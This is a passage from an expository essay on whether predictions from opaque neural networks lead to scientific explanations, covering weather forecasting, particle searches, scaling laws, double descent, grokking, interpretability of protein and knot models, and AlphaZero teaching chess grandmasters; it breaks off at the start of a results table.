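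Suppose errors take 5 days to spread from features 500 kilometres wide to features 1,000 kilometres wide. They would then take about 3.1 days to spread from 250 to 500 kilometres, 2.0 days from 125 to 250, and so on. Measuring ever finer details would therefore gain less and less time, and the total would never exceed 13.5 days. In its strict sense, the "butterfly effect" is this limit on how much time finer measurements can gain.

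Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim (2025) challenged the limit in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*. They used GraphCast, which learned to forecast from decades of past weather. For dates throughout 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with what had happened, and calculated how changing each number in the starting conditions would change the error. They then used the results to adjust the starting conditions, much as engineers adjust a network's weights during training, but kept GraphCast's weights fixed. These adjustments reduced the error ten days ahead by 86% on average, and the forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days.

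This method can't be used to forecast next month's weather, because it requires already knowing that weather. It matters because it raises the question of why forecasts fail after two weeks. The main reason might be poor measurements of today's weather, in which case better measurements could extend forecasts. Or the adjustments might have compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the adjusted starting conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather. If the adjustments corrected real measurement errors, they should help any good model. The largest reduction in Pangu-Weather's error was 21%, after four days. Some of the corrections therefore seem to be real, but much of the benefit was specific to GraphCast.

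*Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023), an earlier study by Tobias Selz and George Craig, gives another reason for doubt. They made very small changes to the starting conditions of Pangu-Weather. Such changes grow extremely fast at first in physics-based simulations, but they barely grew in Pangu-Weather, so anyone relying on the model would conclude that the weather can be predicted indefinitely far ahead. When the initial changes were as large as today's measurement errors, the model behaved much more like the physics-based simulations.

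Selz and Craig did not test GraphCast, but it may well have the same fault, because it was trained on the same kind of records, on a similar grid with points about 28 kilometres apart. If so, its month-long forecasts show how predictable GraphCast is, but are weak evidence of how predictable the atmosphere is.

Even a model with the butterfly effect could produce such a result if its starting conditions were chosen in hindsight. Stein and Raidl use a population formula to illustrate sensitivity to the starting point. Someone who already knew the result of the tenth round could search near the true starting value for one that reproduces it, and would probably find one even if the formula were slightly wrong. Matching the weather of the whole globe is much harder than matching one number, so GraphCast must represent a good deal of how weather develops, but its result does not show that the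 two-week limit is wrong. A better test would be to put the adjusted starting conditions into a detailed physical simulation that reproduces the butterfly effect.

### Unusual collisions

In its 2024 search, the ATLAS collaboration had no surprising prediction to explain. Malone recounts that physicists had already used machine learning to look for the Higgs boson, and that some analyses would have needed more than twice as much data without it. But those physicists knew what a Higgs boson should look like, whereas the 2024 search was for anything unusual.

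The ATLAS physicists trained a network to compress the record of a collision and reconstruct it. A network trained on mostly ordinary collisions reconstructs ordinary ones well and unusual ones badly, so the size of the error indicates how unusual a collision is. The physicists selected the collisions with the largest errors and calculated the combined masses of pairs of particles or particle jets in them. An unknown particle that decayed into such a pair would have produced a bump in the distribution of masses, at the particle's mass. They examined nine kinds of pairs and found no significant bump.

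A new particle could still exist but be too rare to stand out, or it could decay in a way that the network reconstructs accurately. The result sets limits on how often particles of certain masses can appear in the selected collisions. These limits are useful to theorists, even though the result raises no new question.

### How the cases turned out

| Case | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aftershocks | Explained | Distance and slip predict the locations as well as the network did |
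| Murmurations | Explained for modular forms, open for elliptic curves | Zubrilina proved a formula for the larger family |
| Sex from retinas | Open | Some real differences found, but they may be a small part of what the best network uses |
| Matter density from one galaxy | Open, possibly an artefact | The networks can fail on galaxies from other simulation codes |
| Weather beyond two weeks | Probably an artefact | Most of the improvement did not carry over to another model |
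| ATLAS search | Nothing to explain | No significant deviation |

Explaining these predictions did not always teach scientists something new. The explanation for the aftershock predictions was a relation that seismologists already knew. Murmurations led to new mathematics, and the retina study led to new measurements.

This table is not a
 sound basis for estimating how often opaque predictions lead to explanations. These cases, like AlphaFold, are well known because the first results were striking enough for other researchers to follow up. If a network predicts something slightly better than expected and its developers give up after looking for a reason for six months, they seldom publish the work. Lists of physical laws that began as unexplained patterns are selective in a similar way. Particle physicists, unusually, do routinely publish searches that found nothing. To estimate a success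 rate, someone would have to record many opaque predictions when researchers first made them, and check years later whether each had led to an explanation.

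## Unexplained regularities in AI systems themselves

Besides using neural networks to make predictions about aftershocks, retinas and galaxies, researchers have found stable patterns in how networks themselves learn. Barak had these patterns in mind when he compared his field with early quantum physics. Some are still unexplained, while others turned out to follow from fairly simple mathematics.

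### Scaling laws

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its loss is the average of −log *p*. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. The loss on unfamiliar text closely followed the formula

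L = (N<sub>c</sub>/N)<sup>0.076</sup>,

where N is the number of weights and N<sub>c</sub> is a constant, about 8.8 × 10<sup>13</sup>.

Increasing the number of weights tenfold multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.076</sup>, or 0.84, a cut of about 16%. By this formula, a model with a billion weights has a loss of 2.38, equivalent to assigning the right token a probability of 9% every time. A model with ten billion has a loss of 1.99, which corresponds to 14%. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many weights.

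Kaplan and colleagues found similar formulas for the amount of text (exponent 0.095) and computation (exponent 0.050). The shape of the network hardly mattered. A network with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

No accepted theory ruled out scaling laws, so they are unexplained regularities rather than anomalies. But simple theories of learning suggest a much larger exponent. If a model only has to estimate a table of probabilities by counting, its avoidable error shrinks in proportion to 1/D, where D is the amount of data, so ten times the data removes 90% of that error. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for text, ten times the data cuts the loss by only about 20%.

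Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their formulas and could not say when to trust them. They compared the formulas to thermodynamics, which relates the pressure and temperature of a gas without using any facts about its molecules. They hoped someone would find the equivalent of statistical mechanics, which derives those relations from the motion of molecules.

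The original formula also cannot be exactly right, because nobody can predict text perfectly and so the loss has to level off above zero. Researchers now usually add a floor, E, and write L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup>. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, warn that leaving out the floor can reduce an estimated exponent to less than half its correct value. Their exponent for the amount of data is about 0.5 on ordinary web text, five times Kaplan and colleagues' figure. These exponents give theorists a much less clear target than Balmer's constant gave theorists of hydrogen.

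### Deriving an exponent from language

Part of the difficulty is that theorists can derive power laws from several different assumptions. Suppose, for example, that a model has to learn many separate skills, and that the *k*-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*<sup>1.1</sup>. A model that has learned the *n* most common skills still fails on the rarer ones, whose combined frequency is proportional to 1/*n*<sup>0.1</sup>. If the number of skills learned is proportional to the number of weights, the result is a scaling law with an exponent of 0.1. But nobody has an independent way to list the skills in ordinary text, so the 1.1 is chosen to match the observed exponent. Other theories start from the number of dimensions in the data, or from simplified models whose internal features stay fixed during training, unlike those of real language models.

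Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, avoid adjustable numbers by measuring two properties of the text. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance *n* between them, roughly as 1/*n*<sup>β</sup>. In a sample of P tokens, chance produces false correlations of around 1/√P. A model can therefore detect real correlations only up to a distance of about P<sup>1/(2β)</sup>, beyond which they are weaker than the false ones.

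The next token also becomes easier to predict with more of the preceding text, and the uncertainty that further context could remove shrinks as 1/*n*<sup>γ</sup>. If a model makes good use of all the context within its reach, its loss should approach the floor as P<sup>−γ/(2β)</sup>.

For a collection of short children's stories, β was 0.88 and γ was 0.325, so the predicted exponent is 0.325/(2 × 0.88), or 0.185. The predicted exponent for Wikipedia articles is 0.141. For the children's stories, ten times as much text should let a model use context from 3.7 times as far back, which removes about 35% of the avoidable loss. When the researchers trained networks on each collection, the losses fell at close to the predicted rates.

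This is the best derivation so far, but it covers only the amount of text, not the number of weights. The models in the experiments could use a few tens of tokens of context, while the largest commercial models take in more than 100,000. The argument also assumes that a network quickly learns to exploit any correlation it can detect, which the researchers expect to be false for simpler kinds of network. Simon and colleagues cite the result as progress, but list predicting scaling exponents among their field's open problems.

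### Double descent

Statistics textbooks teach that a model can be too simple or too complex. Suppose someone fits a curve to ten slightly inaccurate measurements. A straight line has two adjustable numbers and may miss the real trend. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through every point, but it will swing wildly between them because it also fits the errors. As a model gains adjustable numbers, its error on new data should therefore fall and then rise in a U shape.

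Neural networks often have far more weights than training examples and still predict well. In textbook theory, a model's error on new data follows a U-shaped curve, falling and then rising as the model grows. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), by Belkin and his colleagues, described how the error peaks near the point where the model fits its training data perfectly, then falls again as the model keeps growing, sometimes below the bottom of the U. This anomaly was not entirely new. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) points to related work by physicists in 1989 and 1990.

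*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) re-examined the 2018 experiments on methods other than neural networks. One of them used a decision tree, which classifies images of handwritten digits by applying a series of tests to each image. The 2018 study enlarged the model by first adding branches to a single tree until it could grow no further, then adding more trees and averaging their answers. The second fall in the error began exactly where the study switched from one tree to several. Curth and colleagues could move the peak, or remove it, by switching earlier.

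The same thing happens less visibly in linear regression, where a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there is only one example, with every input equal to 1 and a right answer of 6. With two weights, any pair that adds up to 6 fits perfectly, and the usual method picks the pair with the smallest sum of squares, 3 and 3. With six weights, it picks six 1s. The model has three times as many weights, but the example still determines only their sum. Curth and colleagues proposed a measure of how many numbers a model effectively uses when it makes a prediction. When they plotted the error against this measure, the double descent curves became something like the traditional U shape.

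This explanation is convincing for trees and regression, but the 2023 paper did not test neural networks. The same group took a similar approach to networks in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024), which treats training as a long series of small linear steps. The paper examines a few examples and leaves the general case to later research. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) also reproduces double descent with simple linear models and explains it with decades-old theory, though it accepts that deep learning is mysterious in other ways.

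*Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) estimates that we understand about 95% of double descent. The unexplained part is why a model that fits even the errors in its training data can still predict well, and when it will predict badly.

### Grokking

Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, researchers at OpenAI, wanted to know how many sums a language model had to be trained on before it could add any two numbers. According to MIT Technology Review, their models at first memorised the training sums and failed on new ones. After accidentally leaving some experiments running for days instead of hours, the researchers found that the models could add.

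In *grokking*, a network gets a perfect score on its training examples but keeps failing on new ones for a long time, then quickly improves on them. Engineers would normally stop training long before this improvement, since a network that has memorised its examples seems to have nothing left to learn from them.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what one such network had learned. It added numbers as on a clock, but with 113 hours instead of 12. On an ordinary clock, 9 + 5 = 2. One can calculate this by treating numbers as angles: 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150 degrees, which together make 420 degrees, or one full turn and 60 degrees, and 60 degrees is 2. The network did much the same. It represented each number by the sines and cosines of a few angles, and combined them with the school formula

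cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

The analysis also showed that the improvement was less sudden than it looked. The network began to build this method while it still scored poorly on new sums, and its score jumped only when training removed the memorised answers.

We know what this network learned, and roughly in what order, but there is less agreement about why the general method takes so long to replace memorisation. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) explains the slow change by the penalty that engineers often add for large weights. A general method needs smaller weights than a long list of memorised answers, so the penalty slowly favours it. But *Grokking as the transition from lazy to rich training dynamics* (2024) found grokking in a network trained without such a penalty. It proposes that the network first fits the examples while its weights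 barely move (lazy learning), and only later develops internal features suited to the task (rich learning).

Other researchers suspect that grokking and double descent have a common cause, since in both cases a model improves after its performance seemed to have peaked. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) tries to treat them together.

### The edge of stability

Each training step subtracts the slope of the error, multiplied by the learning rate η, from each weight. In the toy network with a single weight *w* and the error (2*w* − 6)², the slope increases by 8 when *w* increases by 1. This rate of change is the *sharpness* of the error curve. Each step multiplies the difference between *w* and its best value, 3, by 1 − 8η. A learning rate of 0.1 shrinks the difference to a fifth at each step. A learning rate of 0.3 multiplies it by −1.4, so *w* jumps from 1 to 5.8, then to −0.92, moving further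 from 3 with every step.

In general, training on a curve of this kind works only if the sharpness is below 2/η. A network with many weights has a different curvature in each direction, and its sharpness is the largest of these curvatures. Engineers might therefore expect to need a learning rate small enough that the sharpness stays safely below 2/η.

In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained networks using all the training examples at every step. They found that the sharpness rose to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stayed there, so a smaller learning rate led to greater sharpness. The simple theory implies that training should then break down, but the error kept falling over longer periods, though no longer smoothly. The researchers called this regime the *edge of stability*.

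Simon and colleagues describe how theorists have since explained most of it. A real network's sharpness depends on its weights, unlike the toy network's, which is the same everywhere. Suppose the error is *yx*²/2, where *x* and *y* are two weights. The sharpness in the direction of *x* is then *y*. If *y* rises above 2/η, *x* swings back and forth in growing jumps. But the slope in the direction of *y* is *x*²/2, which rises from 0.005 when *x* is 0.1 to 0.5 when *x* is 1, so larger swings push *y* down harder. *y* soon falls below 2/η again, and the swings die out.

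Alex Damian and colleagues worked this out for networks in general in 2022. By 2025 theorists could calculate the average path of the weights during such training, and the results closely matched what happened in realistic networks. They still can't fully explain why the sharpness keeps rising in the first place, and have proved that it does so only for simplified networks. The theory is also less complete for the usual training method, in which each step uses a small random batch of examples. Still, theorists derived a puzzling number from the basic rule of training within about a year.

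### The case that a theory is emerging

Simon and colleagues see such results as the beginning of a science that they call *learning mechanics*. They give five kinds of evidence:

1. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. One type multiplies its input by one set of weights after another, like the two-weight network that multiplies by *a* and then by *b*. These networks learn the strongest patterns in their data first, and real networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones.
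2. Networks become easier to describe as they grow, much as a gas with a vast number of molecules obeys a simple law. The distinction between lazy and rich learning came from studying infinitely wide networks.
3. Short formulas describe some overall quantities, such as the loss and the sharpness.
4. Theorists can disentangle some of the settings that engineers choose before training. If engineers rescale the weights and learning rates in the right way, the best learning rate for a narrow network is also nearly the best for a wide one. They can therefore find it cheaply on a small model.
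5. Different networks often behave alike. For example, image generators with different architectures can produce almost identical pictures from the same random noise.

The fourth kind of evidence is the most persuasive because it lets engineers predict something about a large model before they pay to train it. However, the theory does not fully explain why the method works so well at practical sizes. The third kind is mostly a list of phenomena that still need explaining. The solvable networks in the first kind are still far from realistic, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that each existing model of deep, nonlinear learning covers only a special case.

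They also appeal to history, with their list of physical laws that began as empirical formulas and their comparison with the steam engine. The aeroplane is a similar case. Engineers built aeroplanes partly by trial and error, which helped motivate a theory of aerodynamics. That theory led to better aeroplanes and a better understanding of how birds fly.

Simon and colleagues respond to several sceptical arguments. One is that researchers have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. They answer that networks have worked well only recently, that far more people now study them, and that other sciences also took decades to develop. Another argument is that a large language model is too complicated for any theory. They agree that a complete theory is a long way off, but point out that partial ones, such as the rules for learning rates, are already useful.

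A third sceptical argument is that AI will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues doubt that AI will manage this alone, and add that people need a theory they can understand to oversee AI systems. There is less reason for their doubt now that AI systems have begun to settle open problems in mathematics, but overseers would still need to understand the theory even if AI found it.

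### How much can researchers predict in advance?

Two other papers from 2026 are less optimistic about the field. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare it with a prediction by Darwin. In 1862 he examined an orchid from Madagascar that keeps its nectar at the bottom of a tube almost 30 centimetres long, and inferred that a moth with a tongue of that length must exist. Naturalists found the moth about four decades later. AI researchers, by contrast, usually train a model and then describe what it does, and rarely predict its behaviour beforehand.

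The main exception is the loss, which engineers routinely predict from scaling laws. But a forecast of the loss leaves out much of what people want to know, because individual skills can appear abruptly while the overall loss falls smoothly. Researchers also cannot yet reliably predict which passages of its training text a large model will memorise word for word. And engineers can forecast successfully by fitting a curve to earlier models without knowing what drives the trend, so Biderman and colleagues treat prediction as necessary but not sufficient for a scientific theory.

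They give one example of the approach they recommend. Researchers guessed from how training works that models would be more likely to memorise text that appeared late in training. The first test did not find this effect, but later studies with better methods did.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, similarly argues that most successes in AI come from exploration rather than from confirming a prediction. Nguyen names scaling laws and the theory of infinitely wide networks as frameworks that do support predictions far outside the original data, but even these apply narrowly compared with Newton's law of gravitation.

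These criticisms are compatible with much of what Simon and colleagues say, since they too call current understanding primitive and want more predictions. The evidence suggests that theorists can increasingly predict the loss and sharpness during training and which settings will work well. They have made much less progress in predicting what a trained model will be able to do, which is what surprised Barak.

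### Do these regularities tell us about the world?

Suppose theorists eventually explain everything about how networks learn. They might have learned only about a kind of machine. Simon and colleagues suggest that they would have learned more than that. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Networks with different architectures, and sometimes even different training tasks, often develop similar internal representations.
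2. What such different networks share probably comes from their data rather than from their design.
3. The data come from the world.
4. So by studying what networks share, researchers also study the structure of the world.

Since people produce the text that language models learn from, Simon and colleagues add that its structure may teach us something new about ourselves.

Cagnetta and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this view. In their theory, the exponent of a scaling law depends entirely on two properties of the text. One of these, the rate at which more context makes the next token easier to predict, is hard to measure directly because there are too many possible contexts to count. They estimated it with trained networks and got consistent values from several architectures. An earlier study, which used file compression instead of networks, found a somewhat lower value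 in other texts, mostly news articles. If the method is sound, they have used networks to measure a property of language.

Still, data can differ greatly from the world. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories in this experiment, so the exponent of 0.185 describes the output of other language models. The Wikipedia figure is better evidence about human writing, but only about one kind.

Barkeshli and colleagues raise a more general objection. They found power-law scaling in models trained on data that contain no power laws. Many theorists had assumed that scaling laws take this form because of power laws in the data, such as Zipf's law for the frequency of words. To test this, the researchers generated sequences by moving repeatedly from a point to a randomly chosen neighbour on a random graph of about 8,000 points joined by about 50,000 lines. They then trained small transformers to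 predict the next point, and the loss fell as a power of the number of weights and of the amount of data. The mere existence of a scaling law is therefore weak evidence about what data a network learned from.

The exponents may be more informative. In another experiment, Barkeshli and colleagues replaced ordinary text with simpler and simpler imitations, ending with sequences in which each token depended only on the one before. As the text became simpler, the exponent for the number of weights changed steadily, but the exponent for the amount of data stayed near 0.5. A bell curve's average is likewise more informative than its shape. The shape appears whenever many small independent effects add up, whether someone is measuring people's heights or a telescope's errors, but the average height describes the people measured.

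The claim that networks develop similar representations is also less certain than it sounds. Simon and colleagues note that the amount of similarity depends on how researchers measure it. Biderman and colleagues point out that some popular methods for interpreting networks find plausible patterns even in untrained networks with random weights. Such patterns may come from the input data or researchers' expectations rather than from anything the network has learned.

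How much a regularity can teach us about the world therefore depends on its source. The edge of stability follows from the rule for changing the weights, so the number 2/η contains no information about the photographs or text used in training. Double descent is a fact about fitting models to data, and also occurs with decision trees. The network that learned clock arithmetic found real structure in its data, but mathematicians had known for centuries that one can add by turning around a circle. Scaling exponents are the most promising of the four, because they might depend on properties of language that nobody had measured.

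A theory of learning could also apply to brains. Some artificial networks that process images develop units that respond to edges, as cells in the visual cortex do. Researchers disagree about how far the resemblance goes. Networks that learn by small corrections to billions of weights may have little in common with a child who learns a word after hearing it once or twice.

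## Getting an explanation out of a predictor

Biologists have to study a particular network or its outputs to find out what it has learned about proteins, because even a complete theory of how networks learn would not reveal this.

In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) drew on the experiences of dozens of scientists to describe three ways a computer can help people understand something new. It can act as a microscope that shows people things they cannot observe directly. It can be a source of inspiration, producing a surprising result that people then explain and generalise. Or it can be an agent of understanding, which grasps a theory itself and can explain it to others. In 2022 they knew of no computer that had done this. Like de Regt, they hold that people understand a new idea when they can use it in other situations without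 doing the full calculation.

Their examples of microscopes are simulations. The coronavirus that causes Covid-19 attaches to human cells with a spike protein coated in sugars. Biologists thought of the coating mainly as a shield against antibodies, but simulations of the spike's moving atoms showed that two of the sugars also help to hold it open so that it can attach. Knowing this, a biologist can infer without running a simulation that removing those sugars should weaken the attachment, and laboratory tests confirmed that it does. The researchers had to supply the forces between the atoms to the simulations and recognise what the sugars were doing. An opaque predictor doesn't show the process in this way, so people usually have to treat it as a source of inspiration.

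### Asking which inputs matter

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, like a tangled string with its ends glued together. Mathematicians tell knots apart by numbers that stay the same when you move the loop without cutting it. One, the signature, is an even whole number that comes from algebra. Others come from hyperbolic geometry, a curved geometry that fits the space around many knots. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, suspected that the signature was related to this geometry, but nobody knew how.

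Researchers trained a network to predict a knot's signature from about a dozen geometric measurements. *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (Davis, 2021) reports that they used data on 2.7 million knots and that the network was right 78% of the time. They then calculated how much its output changed when each input changed slightly. Across ten training runs, three inputs affected the output much more than the others, and a second network that received only those three did almost as well.

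The three numbers describe a tube around the knot. If someone cuts open the tube's surface and lays it flat, it forms a parallelogram. One side, of length λ, runs along the knot, and the other runs around the tube. Let *a* be how far the second side extends in the direction of the first, and *b* how far it extends at right angles to it. The mathematicians combined these numbers into a quantity that they called the natural slope,

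slope = λ*a*/(*a*² + *b*²),

which measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle. For one knot with 12 crossings, λ is 27.72, *a* is −1.284 and *b* is 0.5145, so the slope is about −18.6. Half of that is −9.3, and the knot's signature is −8. The slope alone predicted signatures as accurately as all the measurements together.

The mathematicians conjectured that the slope and twice the signature never differ by more than a constant times the volume of the space around the knot, plus another constant. The conjecture held for several large collections of knots, but the mathematicians then constructed knots that violate it. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) explains why it fails. Giving *q* full twists to three strands of a knot that run in the same direction changes the slope by about −9*q*, but twice the signature by only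 about −8*q*. After 100 twists, the difference between them has changed by about 100, while the volume stays below a fixed limit.

The corrected theorem includes another measurement, the injectivity radius, which is small if the space around the knot contains a very short loop, as it does after many twists:

|2σ − slope| ≤ *c* × volume/(injectivity radius)³,

where σ is the signature and *c* is a constant. The proof also explains why the two quantities are related. Mathematicians can calculate the signature from any surface that has the knot as its edge. If the surface is simple, the signature must be close to half the slope at which the surface meets the tube. Davies and colleagues showed how to build a fairly simple surface that meets it at almost exactly the natural slope.

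People chose the measurements, invented the natural slope, found the counterexamples and wrote the proof. Davis argues that the network contributed little and that ordinary statistics would probably have been enough for a dozen inputs, much as Mignan and Broccardo found for aftershocks. He is probably right about the knots, but he accepts that the objection does not apply to another result in the same study, where mathematicians wanted to calculate a short polynomial from a graph that could have 362,880 points. Certain lines in the graph mattered more to the network's predictions than the mathematicians had expected, which helped them find a formula and prove that it works for at least one way of dividing up each graph.

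An input that strongly affects a network's predictions may be the wrong basis for a theory. If two measurements always rise and fall together, one network may use the first and another the second, and we cannot tell from their accuracy which measurement is the cause.

### Distilling a formula

Symbolic regression can automate the guessing of a formula. Vafa and colleagues got only nonsensical force laws when they applied it to their orbit network, but Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues used it to recover Newton's law of gravity from a network trained on the real solar system (*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, 2022).

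They used the positions of the sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all, at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. The network calculated a force for each of the 465 pairs of bodies, then added up the forces on each body and divided the total by an adjustable number to get the body's acceleration. Training adjusted these numbers along with the network's weights. The predicted accelerations were off by about 0.2%.

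The researchers then applied symbolic regression to the part of the network that calculated forces. The program tried over a hundred million formulas and scored them by weighing accuracy against length. The best formula had the form of Newton's law, with a force proportional to *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*². The adjustable numbers matched the masses of the bodies with an average error of 9.1%. When the researchers replaced the network's force calculation with the formula and refitted the masses, the error fell to 1.6%. The formula also predicted orbits more accurately than the network.

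This worked because the researchers had built a good deal of physics into the method:

- Bodies act on each other in pairs, and the forces on each body add up.
- A body's acceleration is the total force on it divided by a fixed number, its mass (Newton's second law).
- Two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other (Newton's third law).
- Only the relative positions of the bodies matter, and turning the whole system in space makes no difference.
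- A short formula is better than a slightly more accurate long one.

The remaining task was to find how the force depends on mass and distance. Newton had to do that and also work out much of this list. Krenn and colleagues warn that people who set out to rediscover a known law may build the answer into their program without noticing. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that their result depended on these assumptions, and they present it as a test of the method.

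The method also cannot guarantee a unique answer, because many formulas can fit the same data. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall noticed that he could account for this if gravity weakened with distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. Over a ten-thousandfold range of distances, the new exponent would change the force by less than two parts in a million, so data with errors of 0.2% could not have ruled it out. Astronomers later rejected Hall's exponent because it gave the wrong motion for the moon, and Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with general relativity. Lemos and colleagues therefore recommend treating the formulas from such a search as a shortlist for further experiments.

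### Reading a network's internal features

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the numbers inside a network represent and how the network combines them. Nanda and colleagues did this for the small network that added numbers as on a clock. In larger networks, an artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a long list.

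Suppose a network that reads proteins has just two internal numbers. A binding site raises the first, a bend raises the second, and a metal atom raises both. If both numbers are high, the protein may have a binding site and a bend, or only a metal atom. The autoencoder tends to report the metal atom because that explanation needs fewer features. This guess is often sensible but can be wrong.

*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes an autoencoder for a protein model with six billion weights. The autoencoder rewrites the model's 2,560 internal numbers at each amino acid as a combination of 64 features from a set of 16,384. The language model GPT-5 then wrote a biological description of every feature. It assigned 2,984 of them to places where other molecules bind and 1,189 to the work of enzymes, which speed up chemical reactions.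 If these descriptions are accurate, the protein model has learned a great deal of known biology. But biologists learn little about proteins from features that match textbook concepts, and the features that match no existing concept are the hardest to describe.

A description can also fit less well than it first appears to. Goodfire, an interpretability company, worked with the Arc Institute on the DNA model Evo 2 and found many features that corresponded to biological concepts. One seemed to detect prophages, stretches of viral DNA that have become part of a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, tested this feature on a new set of genomes. In some, it was active in exactly the right places, but in others it was noisy or active elsewhere. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, it scored 0.636 on average, compared with 0.680 for a neural network classifier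 based on Evo 2.

Even an accurate description does not prove that the network uses the feature. Many networks contain attention links, which pass information between positions in a sequence. *From conservation scores to language models* reports that in protein models up to 63% of the strongest links join amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% by chance. It adds that the models may not rely on this structure to make their predictions. To find out, researchers have to change the network's internal numbers and see whether the output changes as expected.

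*From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) describes a less successful case. Researchers looked inside models trained on the activity of genes in single cells to find out which genes control others. The links they found mostly reflected which genes tend to be active together. Such models were also no better than simpler methods at predicting the effects of disrupting a gene. Posner and colleagues conclude that interpretability explains the model rather than the world, and that researchers should train networks to represent mechanisms from the start.

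Interpreting a model does not remove link uncertainty, but it can suggest a hypothesis about the world, which people can then test separately. Goodfire did this with Pleiades, a model from the company Prima Mente that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. Goodfire's researchers concluded that the fragments' lengths were important, so they trained a much simpler model on those lengths alone. It reached an AUC of 0.78, where guessing gives 0.5. The lengths therefore seem to carry information about the disease, whatever Pleiades does with them. This was only a pilot study, and it does not explain why Alzheimer's disease would affect the fragments.

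### Studying a finished solution

People can also study what the program has produced instead of the program itself. The physicist Mario Krenn and his colleagues wrote a program called MELVIN to design experiments that entangle photons, the particles of light. Entangled photons have a joint state that can't be described by giving each photon its own state. MELVIN combined standard laboratory components, used known physics to calculate the result of each arrangement, and kept the arrangements that worked. It was a search program rather than a neural network, and people could follow its calculations. But one of its designs produced much more entanglement than the physicists expected, and they did not see why.

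They eventually found the principle, which they published in 2017 as "entanglement by path identity". A laser shines through two crystals in a row, each of which occasionally turns a laser photon into a pair of new photons. The physicists line up the crystals so that a pair from the first leaves along exactly the same paths as a pair from the second. Between the crystals, a device changes the first crystal's photons from state 0 to state 1. Nothing then reveals which crystal a pair came from, so quantum mechanics describes the pair as a combination of both possibilities:

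(|0,0⟩ + |1,1⟩)/√2.

The two photons are entangled, though neither crystal produces entangled photons by itself. A physicist who sees this can extend the idea without a computer. Adding a third crystal and another device adds |2,2⟩ to the combination.

Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, report that understanding such a design usually takes weeks. De Regt's account of understanding led Krenn to help develop another program, Theseus, whose solutions are easier to read. Theseus draws an experiment as a graph and removes every part it doesn't need. Each point represents a photon's path, and each line represents a crystal that can send a pair of photons along the two paths it connects. Suppose four paths, A, B, C and D, have crystals on AB, CD, AC and BD. If two crystals each emit a pair, photons can arrive on all four paths in only two ways, from AB and CD or from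 AC and BD. A physicist can see from the graph which possibilities combine in quantum mechanics.

Some solutions remain unexplained after this kind of study. Krenn and two other physicists used AI to design detectors for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space and time. More than a dozen of the designs should be more sensitive than those devised by people. After half a year of analysis, the physicists could calculate how well each design would perform but could not say what general idea made it work. Opacity was not the obstacle, since they could inspect every step of the calculation.

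### Teaching grandmasters

One of Krenn and colleagues' conditions for an agent of understanding is that it can pass on its understanding to a human expert. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether experts could learn from AlphaZero. This Google DeepMind program became far stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself.

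AlphaZero examines many possible continuations in each position. The researchers compared its internal numbers along the continuation it chose with those along worse ones. They looked for weighted sums of these numbers that were higher at every step of the chosen continuation, and treated each sum as a possible concept. They then used example positions for each concept to train an earlier version of AlphaZero that had not yet learned it. They kept a concept only if this training helped the earlier version find the right moves in new examples, which ruled out 97.6% of the candidates. They also removed concepts that already seemed to be present in human games.

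An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), found that strengthening some familiar chess concepts inside AlphaZero led it to solve more puzzles on those themes. This is good evidence that AlphaZero uses directions of this kind when it chooses moves.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the experiment. Each tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

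| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
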